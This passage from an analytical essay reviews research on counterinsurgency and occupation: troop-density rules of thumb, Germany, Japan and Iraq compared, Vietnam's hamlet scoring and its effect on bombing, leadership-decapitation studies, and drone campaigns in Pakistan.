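Lyall and Wilson also compared how much two American divisions in northern Iraq, the heavily mechanized 4th Infantry Division and the lighter 101st Air Assault Division, could learn from the population in 2003 and 2004. The comparison holds the army and the war constant, but the 4th Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home town, Tikrit, where people had more reason to be hostile regardless of how mechanized the division was.

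Later research makes the role of vehicles less clear. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes studies of American and British units rotating through Iraq, which suggest that commanders' choices about how to use their troops matter alongside equipment. Using data for 1989 to 2016, Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relation between mechanization and the number of civilians killed. An army that can't tell fighters from civilians might be expected to kill more civilians, though heavy vehicles may help it win fights sooner.

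### Where the rule of 20 per 1,000 comes from

The rule of thumb of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants goes back to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), published in the US Army War College's journal. He argued that the number of troops should depend on the size of the population and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas, because most of the work is guarding people and keeping them from helping the guerrillas.

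Ordinary American police forces had 2.3 officers per 1,000 people. Among the past operations Quinlivan listed, India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab used 5.7 per 1,000, and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 used 6.6. Only Malaya in 1952 and Northern Ireland reached about 20, and Britain kept up that level in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Quinlivan called his examples "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces had not always won.

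The Malayan figure includes many local people. Of the roughly 111,000 personnel, about 40,000 were regular troops from Britain and the Commonwealth, serving beside the Malay Regiment, and another 71,000 were police and special constables. An occupier that dismisses the local forces therefore adds to its own task, because it has to replace them.

In 2011 Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. More troops per inhabitant in the area of fighting went with more success, but he found no threshold at 20 or any other level, and troop density explained only a small part of why some campaigns succeeded. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, reports that recent studies generally agree that higher troop density goes with more success. One statistical estimate gives an even chance of success at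 16 troops per 1,000 and a 75 percent chance at 40, so an occupier with exactly 20 would have only slightly better than even odds.

Other occupations vary as widely. NATO initially had 60,000 troops in Kosovo, or 30 per 1,000 people in a population of about two million, and the war there did not resume. Vietnam had 180,000 troops in Cambodia, about 25 per 1,000 people, and fought for a decade without ending the resistance.

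Under the rule, Iraq, with 25 million people, required 500,000 personnel. The coalition had about 150,000, or 6 per 1,000. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (October 2003) gave the same ratio. The shortfall of 350,000 was a little smaller than the Iraqi army that the occupation authorities had just dissolved.

### Germany, Japan and Iraq side by side

Many people have compared these three occupations because Germany and Japan went from enemies to prosperous allies, while the occupation of Iraq led to an insurgency. The table compares them on eight points. The troop figures are Edelstein's totals divided by the populations of the time, and they are rough because troop numbers changed from month to month.

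| | West Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 | Iraq after 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of defeat | Allied armies overran the whole country after years of bombing | Bombing ruined the cities, but nobody invaded the main islands | About three weeks of fighting, after which most soldiers went home |
| Surrender | The high command signed | The government signed with the Emperor's approval | Nobody signed |
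| Officials and police | Local offices kept working under Allied rule | National ministries and police kept working | Looters wrecked many ministries, and most police left their posts |
| Purges | Broad at first, largely over by 1949 | About 200,000 people lost the right to hold public office | Senior members of the ruling Baath party lost their jobs |
| Foreign troops per 1,000 people | About 9, then fewer | About 6, then fewer | About 6 |
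| Shared outside enemy | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union, mainly from 1947 | None that most Iraqis agreed on |
| American aid per person, in 2005 dollars | About $600 by 1952 | About $200 by 1952 | About $1,100 by 2006 |
| Domestic divisions | Few within the western zones | Few | Deep, among Shia Arabs, Sunni Arabs and Kurds |

The aid figures come from totals the US Congressional Research Service published in 2006. Japan paid twice as much toward the cost of its occupation as it received in aid.

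Japan is the clearest example of a surviving government helping an occupier. The Emperor announced the surrender by radio on August 15, 1945, and sent members of his family to army headquarters abroad to make sure commanders obeyed. General Douglas MacArthur, the American in charge of the occupation, then issued directives to the Japanese government, whose ministries carried them out. The Americans had little choice but to rely on the ministries, since few of them knew the language or how the country worked.

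The Japanese army disappeared as completely as the Iraqi army later did. But Japanese ministries registered the soldiers, shipped them home from across Asia and discharged them, and the police stayed on duty throughout.

MacArthur kept the Emperor on the throne, although many people in the Allied countries wanted to try him as a war criminal. In January 1946 he warned Washington that a trial could force the United States to keep at least a million troops in Japan indefinitely. That would have been about 14 per 1,000 people, more than twice the initial force. MacArthur had already decided to keep the Emperor, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Still, his estimate gives a sense of how much he thought the occupation depended on the Emperor's cooperation.

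In Germany the Allies arrested the last government two weeks after the surrender and took supreme power. The Americans tried to remove everyone with a significant Nazi past from important offices. Their military government collected around 13 million questionnaires, far more than its staff could process, and handed most of the work to German tribunals in 1946. By 1949 the Americans had abandoned the effort because they needed a working Germany against the Soviet Union. Resistance to the occupation was so slight that in 1946 a police-type force of one constable for every 450 Germans took over internal security in most of the American zone. Quinlivan judged the force entirely adequate for that limited job.

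Unlike Japan, Iraq had no Emperor who could order a surrender. Saddam Hussein was in hiding until December 2003, and no Iraqi institution had the authority to surrender for him. In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the head of the occupation authority, issued two orders within a week. The first barred the top four ranks of the Baath party from public employment and dismissed ordinary members from the three highest levels of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from 20,000 to 100,000. The second order dissolved the army, the defense ministry and the intelligence services. A month later, after former soldiers protested, the authority agreed to pay most of them a monthly stipend.

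Bremer's defenders say that he abolished an army that no longer existed, since the soldiers had already gone home and looters had stripped their barracks. They add that Shia and Kurdish leaders would have bitterly opposed bringing it back. His critics answer that Iraqi officers were already talking to the Americans about recalling their men. Both can be right about the facts. The army had collapsed before the order, but the order ended the attempt to put it back together, and several hundred thousand trained men learned from it that they had no future in the new state.

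### What three cases can and cannot settle

Troop density alone can't explain why Japan was calm and Iraq wasn't, because both occupations began with about 6 soldiers per 1,000 people. Aid alone can't explain it either, since Iraq received the most per person. The occupiers in all three countries purged officials and abolished the army, so neither step is enough to produce an insurgency.

Troop density also fell in Germany and Japan, where the Americans withdrew troops because nobody was attacking them, but rose in Iraq because of the violence. At the peak in 2007, coalition and Iraqi forces together came to about 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. Simply comparing averages over the whole period could therefore make it look as if more troops cause more violence.

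Germany and Japan look broadly alike, and Iraq looks different, on the other five points: the scale of defeat, a surrender by someone with authority, working officials and police, a shared enemy and domestic unity. Any of these could be decisive, or none might work without the others. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and these three occupations cover only two of them. A fourth case would help only if it met some of the conditions but not others, and people picked these three because their outcomes were dramatic.

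Comparing similar occupations is more informative. The United States occupied South Korea at the same time as Japan and against the same Soviet threat, but met much popular resistance. Edelstein points out that Korea had suffered little war damage and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule, which supports his condition that the occupied population must need help. But the Korean administration had also been largely Japanese, so the Americans had no established national government to work through, and this could explain the resistance equally well.

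The timing weakens the argument that a shared enemy kept occupied Japan calm. Americans and Japanese began to treat the Soviet Union as the main danger around 1947, when the occupation had already been calm for two years. The Soviet threat probably better explains why the United States stayed and paid for recovery than why its soldiers met no armed resistance in 1945. It may have mattered sooner in Germany, since millions of people had fled from the Soviet army.

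The scale of defeat is a more plausible explanation for the quiet occupations of Germany and Japan, since most people in both countries could see in 1945 that fighting on was hopeless. But Germany was also quiet under occupation after 1918, though foreign armies had barely entered it before the armistice. American troops entering the Rhineland expected hatred but found almost none.

Domestic divisions clearly mattered in Iraq, where the fall of Saddam Hussein ended the Sunni Arab minority's dominance. But such divisions don't make calm impossible, since Bosnia was at least as divided and did not return to war.

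Edelstein thinks the choice between ruling directly and ruling through a local government made little difference, because the United States ruled Germany directly and Japan through its own government, and succeeded in both. But the two occupations may have had more in common than this suggests, since Germans staffed the town halls, courts and police stations even under direct rule. In Iraq the occupiers began with almost no such local staff, so they had to find their opponents, guard the roads and run the offices largely by themselves. Of the five remaining explanations, the presence of local staff has the clearest link to the daily burden of control, and it is the one an occupier can do most about. Three cases can't prove it, especially since the Iraqi police had left their posts before Bremer signed any orders.

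In 2004, when the outcome was still open, Edelstein judged that the occupation of Iraq was heading for failure on all three of his conditions. American troops left in 2011 and had to return in 2014, after the Islamic State group captured Mosul. He had counted the first American occupation of Cuba as a failure because the troops had to go back four years later, so by his standard Iraq failed too. One correct forecast is modest support for his argument, but he made it without the hindsight that affects the other 24 cases.

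### What better information could have supplied

Some of the mistakes in Iraq came from a lack of knowledge. The first order used party rank as a stand-in for guilt, so it removed teachers and engineers who had joined to get a job along with people who had informed on their neighbors. American forces captured millions of pages of Baath party files. Software that could read and translate Arabic documents in bulk might have distinguished between many of these people within weeks and found the addresses and bank details needed to pay the soldiers. Current language models are also much better suited to processing the 13 million German questionnaires than clerks were in 1946.

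Even so, a file records what someone did under the old government, and the occupier also needs to know what that person will do under the new one. Faster sorting of files would not have kept the German purge going either, because the Americans ended it when they decided that they needed experienced people more than people with clean records. A better system would have identified officials with Nazi pasts more accurately, but the Americans would still have needed those officials.

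Machine translation could also replace some of the local knowledge that the occupiers of Japan got from Japanese officials, but it would be less useful to soldiers who rarely talk to residents. If Lyall and Wilson are right, armies lost information because they put machines between themselves and the population, and drones and cameras continue that trend. Whether sensors can make up for the lost conversations depends on what people do in view of a camera and what they will tell only to someone they trust. Records of raids and informants from Iraq offer some evidence on this.

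Better information could not have produced an Iraqi with the authority to surrender, or an outside enemy that Sunnis, Shia and Kurds all feared more than they feared each other. The coalition would have needed fewer guards if it had found opponents more accurately, but with 6 soldiers per 1,000 people it would still have struggled to protect witnesses and keep the power stations running.

Collecting information about people may even make an occupier's promise to leave less believable. If it registers every inhabitant and installs cameras on every street, residents have reason to suspect that it plans to stay or to hand the system to a local government it has chosen. The Italian handovers of 1943 were convincing because the Allies visibly gave up power over places they could have kept. To earn the same trust while running a surveillance network, an occupier would have to let the inhabitants'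 own government switch it off.

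## Vietnam: pacification scores and the natural experiments they made possible

In January 1967 the United States began grading South Vietnam's hamlets every month on how secure they were from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. South Vietnam was an American ally, not an occupied country, but the Americans wanted much the same there as they later wanted in Iraq, a local government that could control its own people after foreign troops left. They called the effort to bring the countryside under that government pacification. Critics have attacked the grades ever since, but a rounding rule in the computer program that produced them also affected which hamlets the Americans bombed, so the grades now provide some of the best evidence on how bombing affects control.

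### Counting bodies

American policy between 1965 and 1967 centered on attrition and pacification, and officials built a reporting system for each (Travis 1990, *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968*). To measure attrition, they estimated enemy strength and counted enemy dead. They hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and defection than they could recruit.

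Suppose the Viet Cong recruited 7,000 people a month and American units reported killing 9,000. If a third of the reported dead were civilians or made up, only 6,000 insurgents had died and the insurgency was growing, but headquarters would conclude from the reports that it was shrinking.

Officers had good reason to report high counts because the Army treated enemy dead as one of its main measures of success. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites a 1970 report by the Army's general counsel on whether this encouraged troops to break the rules about when they could fire. The general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. In a later survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam, only 19 percent said the whole chain of command had followed those rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969.

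The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, later revealed that some senior officials had doubted the strategy early on. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told President Johnson that pacification had if anything gone backward, despite heavy enemy losses. In 1967 his analysts argued that the enemy chose the time and place of most battles, and so could limit its losses to what it could replace. If they were right, even an accurate body count would have been a poor measure of progress.

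### A grade for every hamlet

McNamara asked for something better, and the result was the Hamlet Evaluation System. An American adviser, usually an Army major, lived in each of South Vietnam's districts with a small staff. Every month he rated each hamlet in his district, typically about 36, on military, political, economic and social conditions. Officers at province level reviewed the ratings and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them. The grades ran from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), with a separate category for hamlets the Viet Cong controlled outright.

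The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, an American research company, to check the advisers' work. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues compared the advisers' ratings with those of their own analysts and of villagers interviewed by students from Saigon. They found the system reasonably reliable for tracking trends in security, but less clearly so for economic and social development. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese tended to give more reliable ratings.

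This check could show only whether different observers agreed, not whether their ratings were true, because, as Pool and colleagues pointed out, nobody had an independent measure of pacification. If the adviser didn't know the Viet Cong were present and the villagers were too frightened to mention them, both would rate the hamlet as secure.

The ratings also reflected on the adviser's own work, which gave him a reason to inflate them. Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisers did so, but recommended that superiors reward candor rather than progress and stop asking advisers to justify changes. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, later wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily and raised their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, since the scores tended to worsen during the period they studied, 1970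 to 1972.

Another problem was that security grades mostly measured whether the Viet Cong were present. People in a hamlet without guerrillas might still be going along with both sides, like the farmer in Hiep Hoa.

The grades also became targets. In late 1968 the Accelerated Pacification Campaign set out to drive the Viet Cong from hamlets graded D or E. A target like this gives officials a reason to concentrate on hamlets close to the next grade and to rate the results generously.

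### From 169 answers to one letter

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. From July 1969, advisers and their staffs answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grade from their answers.

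The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with equal chances that the hamlet was an A, B, C, D or E, and updated them after each answer. Suppose one question is whether armed insurgents entered the hamlet last month, and the answer is no. If that answer is 90 percent likely in an A hamlet, 70 percent in a B, 50 percent in a C, 30 percent in a D and 10 percent in an E, the chances become 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 percent. Counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1, the average is 3.8. After the last question in the group, the program rounded the average to a whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores into a single grade.

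Small differences in scores could therefore change a hamlet's grade. In a simplified version with two groups, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.50 has both rounded to 5 and gets an A. If the second score is 4.49, it rounds to 4, and the program averages the 5 and the 4 and rounds down to a B.

The percentages came from a survey of military officers. Their answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The computer was therefore applying the officers' opinions, though more consistently than an adviser could have.

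### How rounding changed the bombing

More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not based on current intelligence. Commanders planned most strikes in advance to fill a quota, and they considered the hamlet's grade among other factors. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a rounding cutoff with hamlets just above it, which were nearly identical except for the grade.

Scoring just below a cutoff rather than just above it raised the share of months in which a hamlet had bombing or shelling near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, when the average share was 28 percent. The gap averaged 4.4 points until the American withdrawal in 1973. It lasted because bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made more bombing likely.

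Several checks support the comparison. Nobody saw the unrounded scores, so advisers could not have deliberately moved a hamlet over a cutoff. Hamlets just above and just below a cutoff had similar histories of bombing and insurgent attacks. In 1969, when the computer calculated the new grades but the military did not yet distribute them, the cutoffs made no difference to bombing. Dell and Querubin also found that in the following quarter, ground troops were no more likely to operate near hamlets just below a cutoff than near those just above it.

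They then estimated how average bombing changed a hamlet, compared with no bombing at all.

| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 points |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
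| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local part-time fighters, so their growth suggests that bombing created new insurgents instead of just attracting existing ones from elsewhere. The losses in taxes, committees and schools matter just as much, because a government needs all three to control a place.

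These estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The cutoffs changed bombing by only about 4 points, but the table shows the effect of a 26-point change, from no bombing to the average amount. The table's figures are therefore about six times the observed effect, and they rest on the assumption that each additional month of bombing does the same damage. The effect on guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

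The results apply mostly to strikes made on weak information, because planners with good intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade. According to The Diplomat's *How US Aerial Bombing During the Vietnam War Backfired* (2016), supporters of air power think modern precision prevents such a backlash, but their predecessors made the same claim about the weapons of the 1960s.

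Dell and Querubin checked other records because advisers who wanted to justify more bombing might have reported more insurgents in bombed hamlets. Surveys by Vietnamese interviewers showed a similar pattern, as did military data on where American troops later had to fight. The estimated effects were also similar in the hamlet data that South Vietnamese officials continued to collect for a year after the Americans left.

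Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, thought bombing, as a show of ruthless power, would convince peasants that the government was going to win. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that bombing the countryside would drive people into the cities, where the government could control them. Dell and Querubin found no large movement out of bombed hamlets, and little sign that people in neighboring hamlets became less willing to help the Viet Cong. The results better fit Kalyvas's argument about indiscriminate violence, since villagers who avoided the Viet Cong could be bombed anyway.

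### Bombing and control in 1969

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, reached a similar conclusion for an earlier period. They covered more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969 and counted the air strikes pilots reported within two kilometers of each. They measured control on a five-level scale from the hamlet data, based on the activity of nearby Viet Cong military units.

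The effect of bombing is hard to measure because the Americans mostly bombed places the Viet Cong already held. Hamlets under full Viet Cong control came under attack about ten times as often as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same level of control in July. Among those fully under the Viet Cong, 74 percent of the hamlets bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. Among those moderately under the Viet Cong, 39 percent of the bombed hamlets had moved toward the government, compared with 50 percent of those not bombed.

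Bombed hamlets might have had stronger insurgents to begin with, in ways the July rating missed. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones of similar size, wealth, terrain and surroundings. Bombing still raised the chance that a hamlet fully under the Viet Cong would stay there by about 13 percentage points. Matching can't correct for unrecorded differences, though, and the researchers had no data on ground operations.

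They also used a hamlet's control in July and August to predict its bombing in September, and then tested whether predicted bombing was associated with a loss of control by December. This method is valid only if, once September control is taken into account, earlier control affects December control solely through bombing. Dell and Querubin think that is unlikely. The size of the estimates supports their doubt, because in one version the estimated effect of bombing is more than nine steps on a five-level scale.

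The simpler comparisons are more believable, and they show an effect in the same direction as the rounding experiment. The two studies cover different years and use different designs and bombing records, but both depend on the hamlet data, so they are not fully independent.

Bombing or shelling civilians doesn't always strengthen insurgents. Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of Chechen villages reduced rebel attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen communities could pressure rebels who were organized locally, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support. They also point out that Lyall measured attacks rather than control, and rebels who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there.

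### The Marines and the Army

Dell and Querubin also compared two American ways of fighting. The Marines ran the northernmost military region until 1970 and placed small units in villages to work with local forces and build schools and clinics. The Army ran the region to the south and relied mostly on large raids and heavy firepower. When the Army replaced a Marine division in some districts in 1967, it fired 88 percent of its shells there at no specific target, and people became refugees five times as fast as before.

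The researchers compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometers of the boundary. On the Marine side, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. Health care and schooling were also better. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to tell interviewers that they liked Americans, but this comparison covers hamlets up to 100 kilometers from the boundary because too few surveys took place near it.

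But the Viet Cong's political organization was active in about 87 percent of cases on both sides. If these ratings are right, the Marines kept fighters away without breaking the network that recruited people and collected taxes for the insurgents.

This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding, because the two sides of the boundary differed in more than strategy. The Marine side had more roads before the war, and Marine officers could spend a full year in combat posts while Army officers spent six months. Bombing was also somewhat lighter on the Marine side, though the difference could be due to chance. The results suggest that protecting villages worked better than heavy firepower, but they can't show which part of the Marines' approach mattered, or whether staying out would have been better still.

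### A safer countryside and a government that fell

The scores are more useful for comparing hamlets than for judging whether the United States was winning. Kocher and colleagues argue that even if advisers inflated every hamlet's grade, comparisons between hamlets would still be valid. They add that different agencies collected the bombing and control data, and that nobody would have falsified both to show that American bombing had failed.

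There is also evidence that pacification advanced after the Viet Cong's losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968. In documents captured in 1969, communists expressed frustration at the government's progress in the countryside. By 1971 most hamlets had shifted to government control. These gains are hard to reconcile with Dell and Querubin's remark that pacification scores tended to fall, although North Vietnam's invasion in 1972 may explain part of the decline.

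Even if the rural gains were real, they did not save the government. South Vietnam collapsed in the spring of 1975 under a conventional attack from the North, two years after American forces had left, according to a War on the Rocks review of Andrew Gawthorpe's book on American nation-building. Beating guerrillas and stopping tanks are different tasks, as defenders of pacification can fairly point out, but the United States wanted a state that could survive without American troops. A monthly report on hamlets could not show whether the army would fight without American air support or whether officials would stay at their posts, and some of the security it recorded depended on American soldiers and money.

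### Scoring people by computer

*Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes the Hamlet Evaluation System as a new type of data processing that combined a population database with monthly surveys. Modern surveillance software can do the same for individuals, and some of the problems in Vietnam would recur.

An error that barely matters in a national average can do serious harm in a decision about one place or person. Pool and colleagues had warned that some ratings were too unreliable for judging individual hamlets, but planners later used the revised grades to help choose which hamlets to bomb. Unrounded scores would have given them more detail, but a decision to bomb or arrest still needs a cutoff, and the hamlets or people just on either side of it will be almost the same.

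Acting on a score can also make the score look accurate. Planners bombed a hamlet partly because its grade was low, the bombing strengthened the insurgents, and the next grade was lower. Someone who looked only at the grades would have seen a dangerous hamlet becoming more dangerous, as expected, and missed the effect of the bombing. An occupier that arrested people because of a risk score could make the same mistake if the arrests turned their relatives against it.

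The Americans had enough data to discover this during the war by comparing hamlets near the cutoffs, or they could have left some low-graded hamlets unbombed to see what happened. Dell and Querubin could do the analysis decades later partly because lawyers in a case involving IBM, which made the computers, had subpoenaed the data tapes. Better software would make such tests easier, but commanders would still have to be willing to learn that their operations were failing.

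Cameras and phone records could replace many of the adviser's answers, which career concerns might distort. But someone would still decide which readings count as security, and superiors who want to see progress could pressure that person instead. The people under observation also have reasons to distort the data, as the North Vietnamese did when they deceived American sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

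## Incident data on mass raids and the killing of leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan

In Vietnam, the Americans often bombed a hamlet without knowing who in it was an insurgent. In Iraq, special operations forces tracked down individuals using intercepted phone calls, drone video, interrogations and captured computers. According to Kalyvas's theory, this selective violence should have worked much better than the bombing, and the coalition recorded enough attacks for researchers to test that prediction. The raids badly damaged the insurgents, but a few years later the Iraqi government lost much of the north and west of the country to the same group.

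### From 18 raids a month to 300

The American task force behind the raids had trained for hostage rescues and rare, carefully prepared strikes. By 2004 its main opponent was al-Qaeda in Iraq, a network of cells that made bombs, moved money and planned attacks. The task force was good at raids but slow to identify its next targets. According to Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, captured electronic media piled up in storage rooms while teams waited days for a lead.

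That summer Colonel Bennet Sacolick showed the task force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, a slide listing five steps. The task force would identify someone worth pursuing (find), establish where he was (fix), and capture or kill him (finish). It would then question prisoners and copy their phones and papers (exploit), and use the results to work out whom to raid next (analyze). As an explanation in Small Wars Journal points out, older methods concentrated on the raid itself, while this one made intelligence the main effort. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), co-written by the task force's former intelligence chief, Flynn, recommends the same cycle to other officers.

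Forces relied on phone signals and drone video for much of the work of finding targets and pinning down their locations. A phone's signal shows roughly where the handset is and drone video shows a man leaving a house, but neither shows who he is. Analysts who had both could send a drone to watch the house the signal came from, check whether the man there matched informants' descriptions, and follow his visitors home to get more addresses.

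*The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018) bases its account of the task force mostly on interviews with its commanders. The commanders brought in analysts from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, and let lower-ranking officers decide on raids. In an interview quoted by the blog Isegoria, McChrystal said that within about two years they could complete the cycle of raiding and analyzing intelligence three times in a night, and that the later targets were people they hadn't known existed earlier that evening. The task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

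The commanders didn't think they could map the whole network. They targeted middle managers, such as the people who ran bomb workshops, and tried to remove them faster than the group could replace them, so that each replacement would be younger and less experienced.

American and allied forces later did the same in Afghanistan on a larger scale. The Long War Journal (2010) reports the coalition's own figures of about 7,100 missions between May 30 and December 2, 2010, or 38 a night. Coalition forces killed or captured more than 600 insurgent leaders, killed over 2,000 other fighters and captured over 4,100. That is about one person per mission and one leader for every 12 missions. These numbers, like the body counts in Vietnam, don't measure how quickly the enemy replaced its losses. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

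### Whether killing leaders breaks a group

Before the raids, most research on decapitation looked at the top leaders of terrorist and insurgent groups. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases in which a group lost a leader. In about 17 percent of them the group collapsed within two years, which was her measure of success. She called decapitation "a misguided strategy". Groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups that kept theirs, and decapitation often seemed to backfire against large, old, religious and separatist groups.

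Three years later, two articles in the same journal issue reached the opposite conclusion. In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008. He measured whether a group ended, because databases of attacks are unreliable. One widely used database, for example, lists "unknown groups" as responsible for 36 percent of its attacks. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that hadn't, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

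The raw counts show a smaller effect than Price's model does. By 2008, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended (71 percent), compared with 44 of the 76 that had not lost one (58 percent). The model also accounts for when groups lost their leaders and when they ended. Groups that survive longer have more chances to lose a leader, so a simple count understates the effect.

Price and Jordan agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Only 40 of Price's 131 groups (30 percent) ended within two years of losing a leader. He found that the effect was strongest when a group was new, fell by half over ten years and might disappear after twenty. Jordan reports a similar limit of twenty years. In *Article Review 15*, her review of both articles, Jordan (2012) objects that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the collapse.

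Governments often catch a leader when his group is already losing, so the group's collapse may have little to do with his capture. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* addresses this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. It covers 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader, 46 of them successful, in 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003. Governments choose when to try, but whether they succeed depends a lot on luck. In 1916, for instance, American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank about half of it and was only slightly ill. Successful and failed attempts also took place in similar countries and terrain, although the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations.

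In years when an attempt to remove an insurgent leader succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end (plausibly about 12 to 43) than in years when an attempt failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Years with failed attempts did not clearly differ from years with no attempt, so the gap doesn't seem to come from failures making insurgents angrier.

Johnston's estimates for the number of attacks vary much more across models. His simplest model gives about 24 percent more attacks after a success, which could be chance, while the models with more controls give 52 and 81 percent fewer. In his study, a campaign counts as ended when its violence falls below a minimum level, whether or not the government collects taxes or runs courts in the area afterwards.

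Jordan points out that the data stop in 2003, just before the United States began killing leaders on a large scale, and that many later killings did not break the targeted group. The data also cover only top leaders, while the task force in Iraq mostly pursued the middle ranks. None of these studies deals with heads of state such as Khamenei, whose governments can replace them.

Jordan and Price disagree most directly about religious groups. Price concluded that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. In his counts, 16 of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader ended, compared with 23 of the 36 nationalist groups that did. Among groups that kept their leaders, 3 of 17 religious groups ended, compared with 23 of 38 nationalist ones. Losing a leader therefore seems to make more difference to a religious group, but these counts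 don't show that it leaves religious groups more likely to end than nationalist ones.

In a later book, Jordan covers more than 1,000 killings and captures of leaders in 180 groups, and attributes groups' survival to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Hamas, which provides social services, has survived 81 such incidents, according to a review by NDU Press (2023). In *No Silver Bullets*, Tankel introduces a discussion of the book in which Craig Whiteside, a scholar of the Islamic State, criticizes the book's data on attacks. The database Jordan used lists five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, but Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, over 90 percent of which claim at least one attack. A study that relies on such data could miss a large rise or fall in attacks.

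Whiteside still thinks she is right. He argues that killing Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the founder of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006 helped the group, because the group replaced him, a controversial foreigner, with a little-known Iraqi and worked out rules for choosing successors.

### Drones in Pakistan

Two studies of the American drone program in Pakistan seem to contradict each other. In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) compared what terrorist groups did after a drone killed their leader with what they did after a drone missed him. In three of the six months after a hit, groups carried out between 48 and 70 percent more attacks than after a miss. She attributes the difference to new leaders struggling to control their followers.

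Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole drone program and found 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, which had about 21 a month the year before. They think the strikes explain only part of the drop. Insurgents who expected drones to find them stopped using phones, traveled less and began to suspect one another.

Both findings can be true, because Rigterink compares hits with misses when drones were already overhead, while Mir and Moore compare violence with and without the program. Suppose the program cut attacks from 21 a month to 10, and killing a leader then raised them by half. There would be 15 attacks a month, more than after a miss but fewer than before the program. If so, constant surveillance reduced violence more than the deaths of leaders did.

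Mir (2018) argues in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* that the results of a counterterrorism campaign depend on how well a state can identify people in an area and how quickly it acts on what it learns. This suggests that AI could make such campaigns more effective, since software can help with both. But the US drones in Pakistan only held down armed groups. They couldn't settle disputes or collect taxes in an area where the Pakistani state had little authority.

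### What makes people inform

Phones and drones supplied some of the information, but much of it still came from residents, and three studies of Iraq looked at what affected their willingness to help. In Kalyvas's example, a resident who values getting rid of an enemy at 33 and his own life at 100 informs on the enemy if the risk of being killed for it is below about one in three.

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), argue that public services can change this calculation. If a clinic worth 10 to a resident will stay open only if the insurgents leave, his gain from informing rises to 43, and he will take a risk of up to 43 percent. Insurgents then have to be more careful, and attacks fall. This works only if the clinic depends on who controls the area, because a benefit that people keep whoever wins gives them no added reason to inform.

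A study of Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2008 found that those with more reconstruction spending had more violence, because commanders sent money to the more violent places. Within each district, however, extra spending by local commanders was associated with less violence, especially from 2007. Later work by the same group found that projects costing less than about $50,000 reduced violence the most, particularly where troops were present to protect them.

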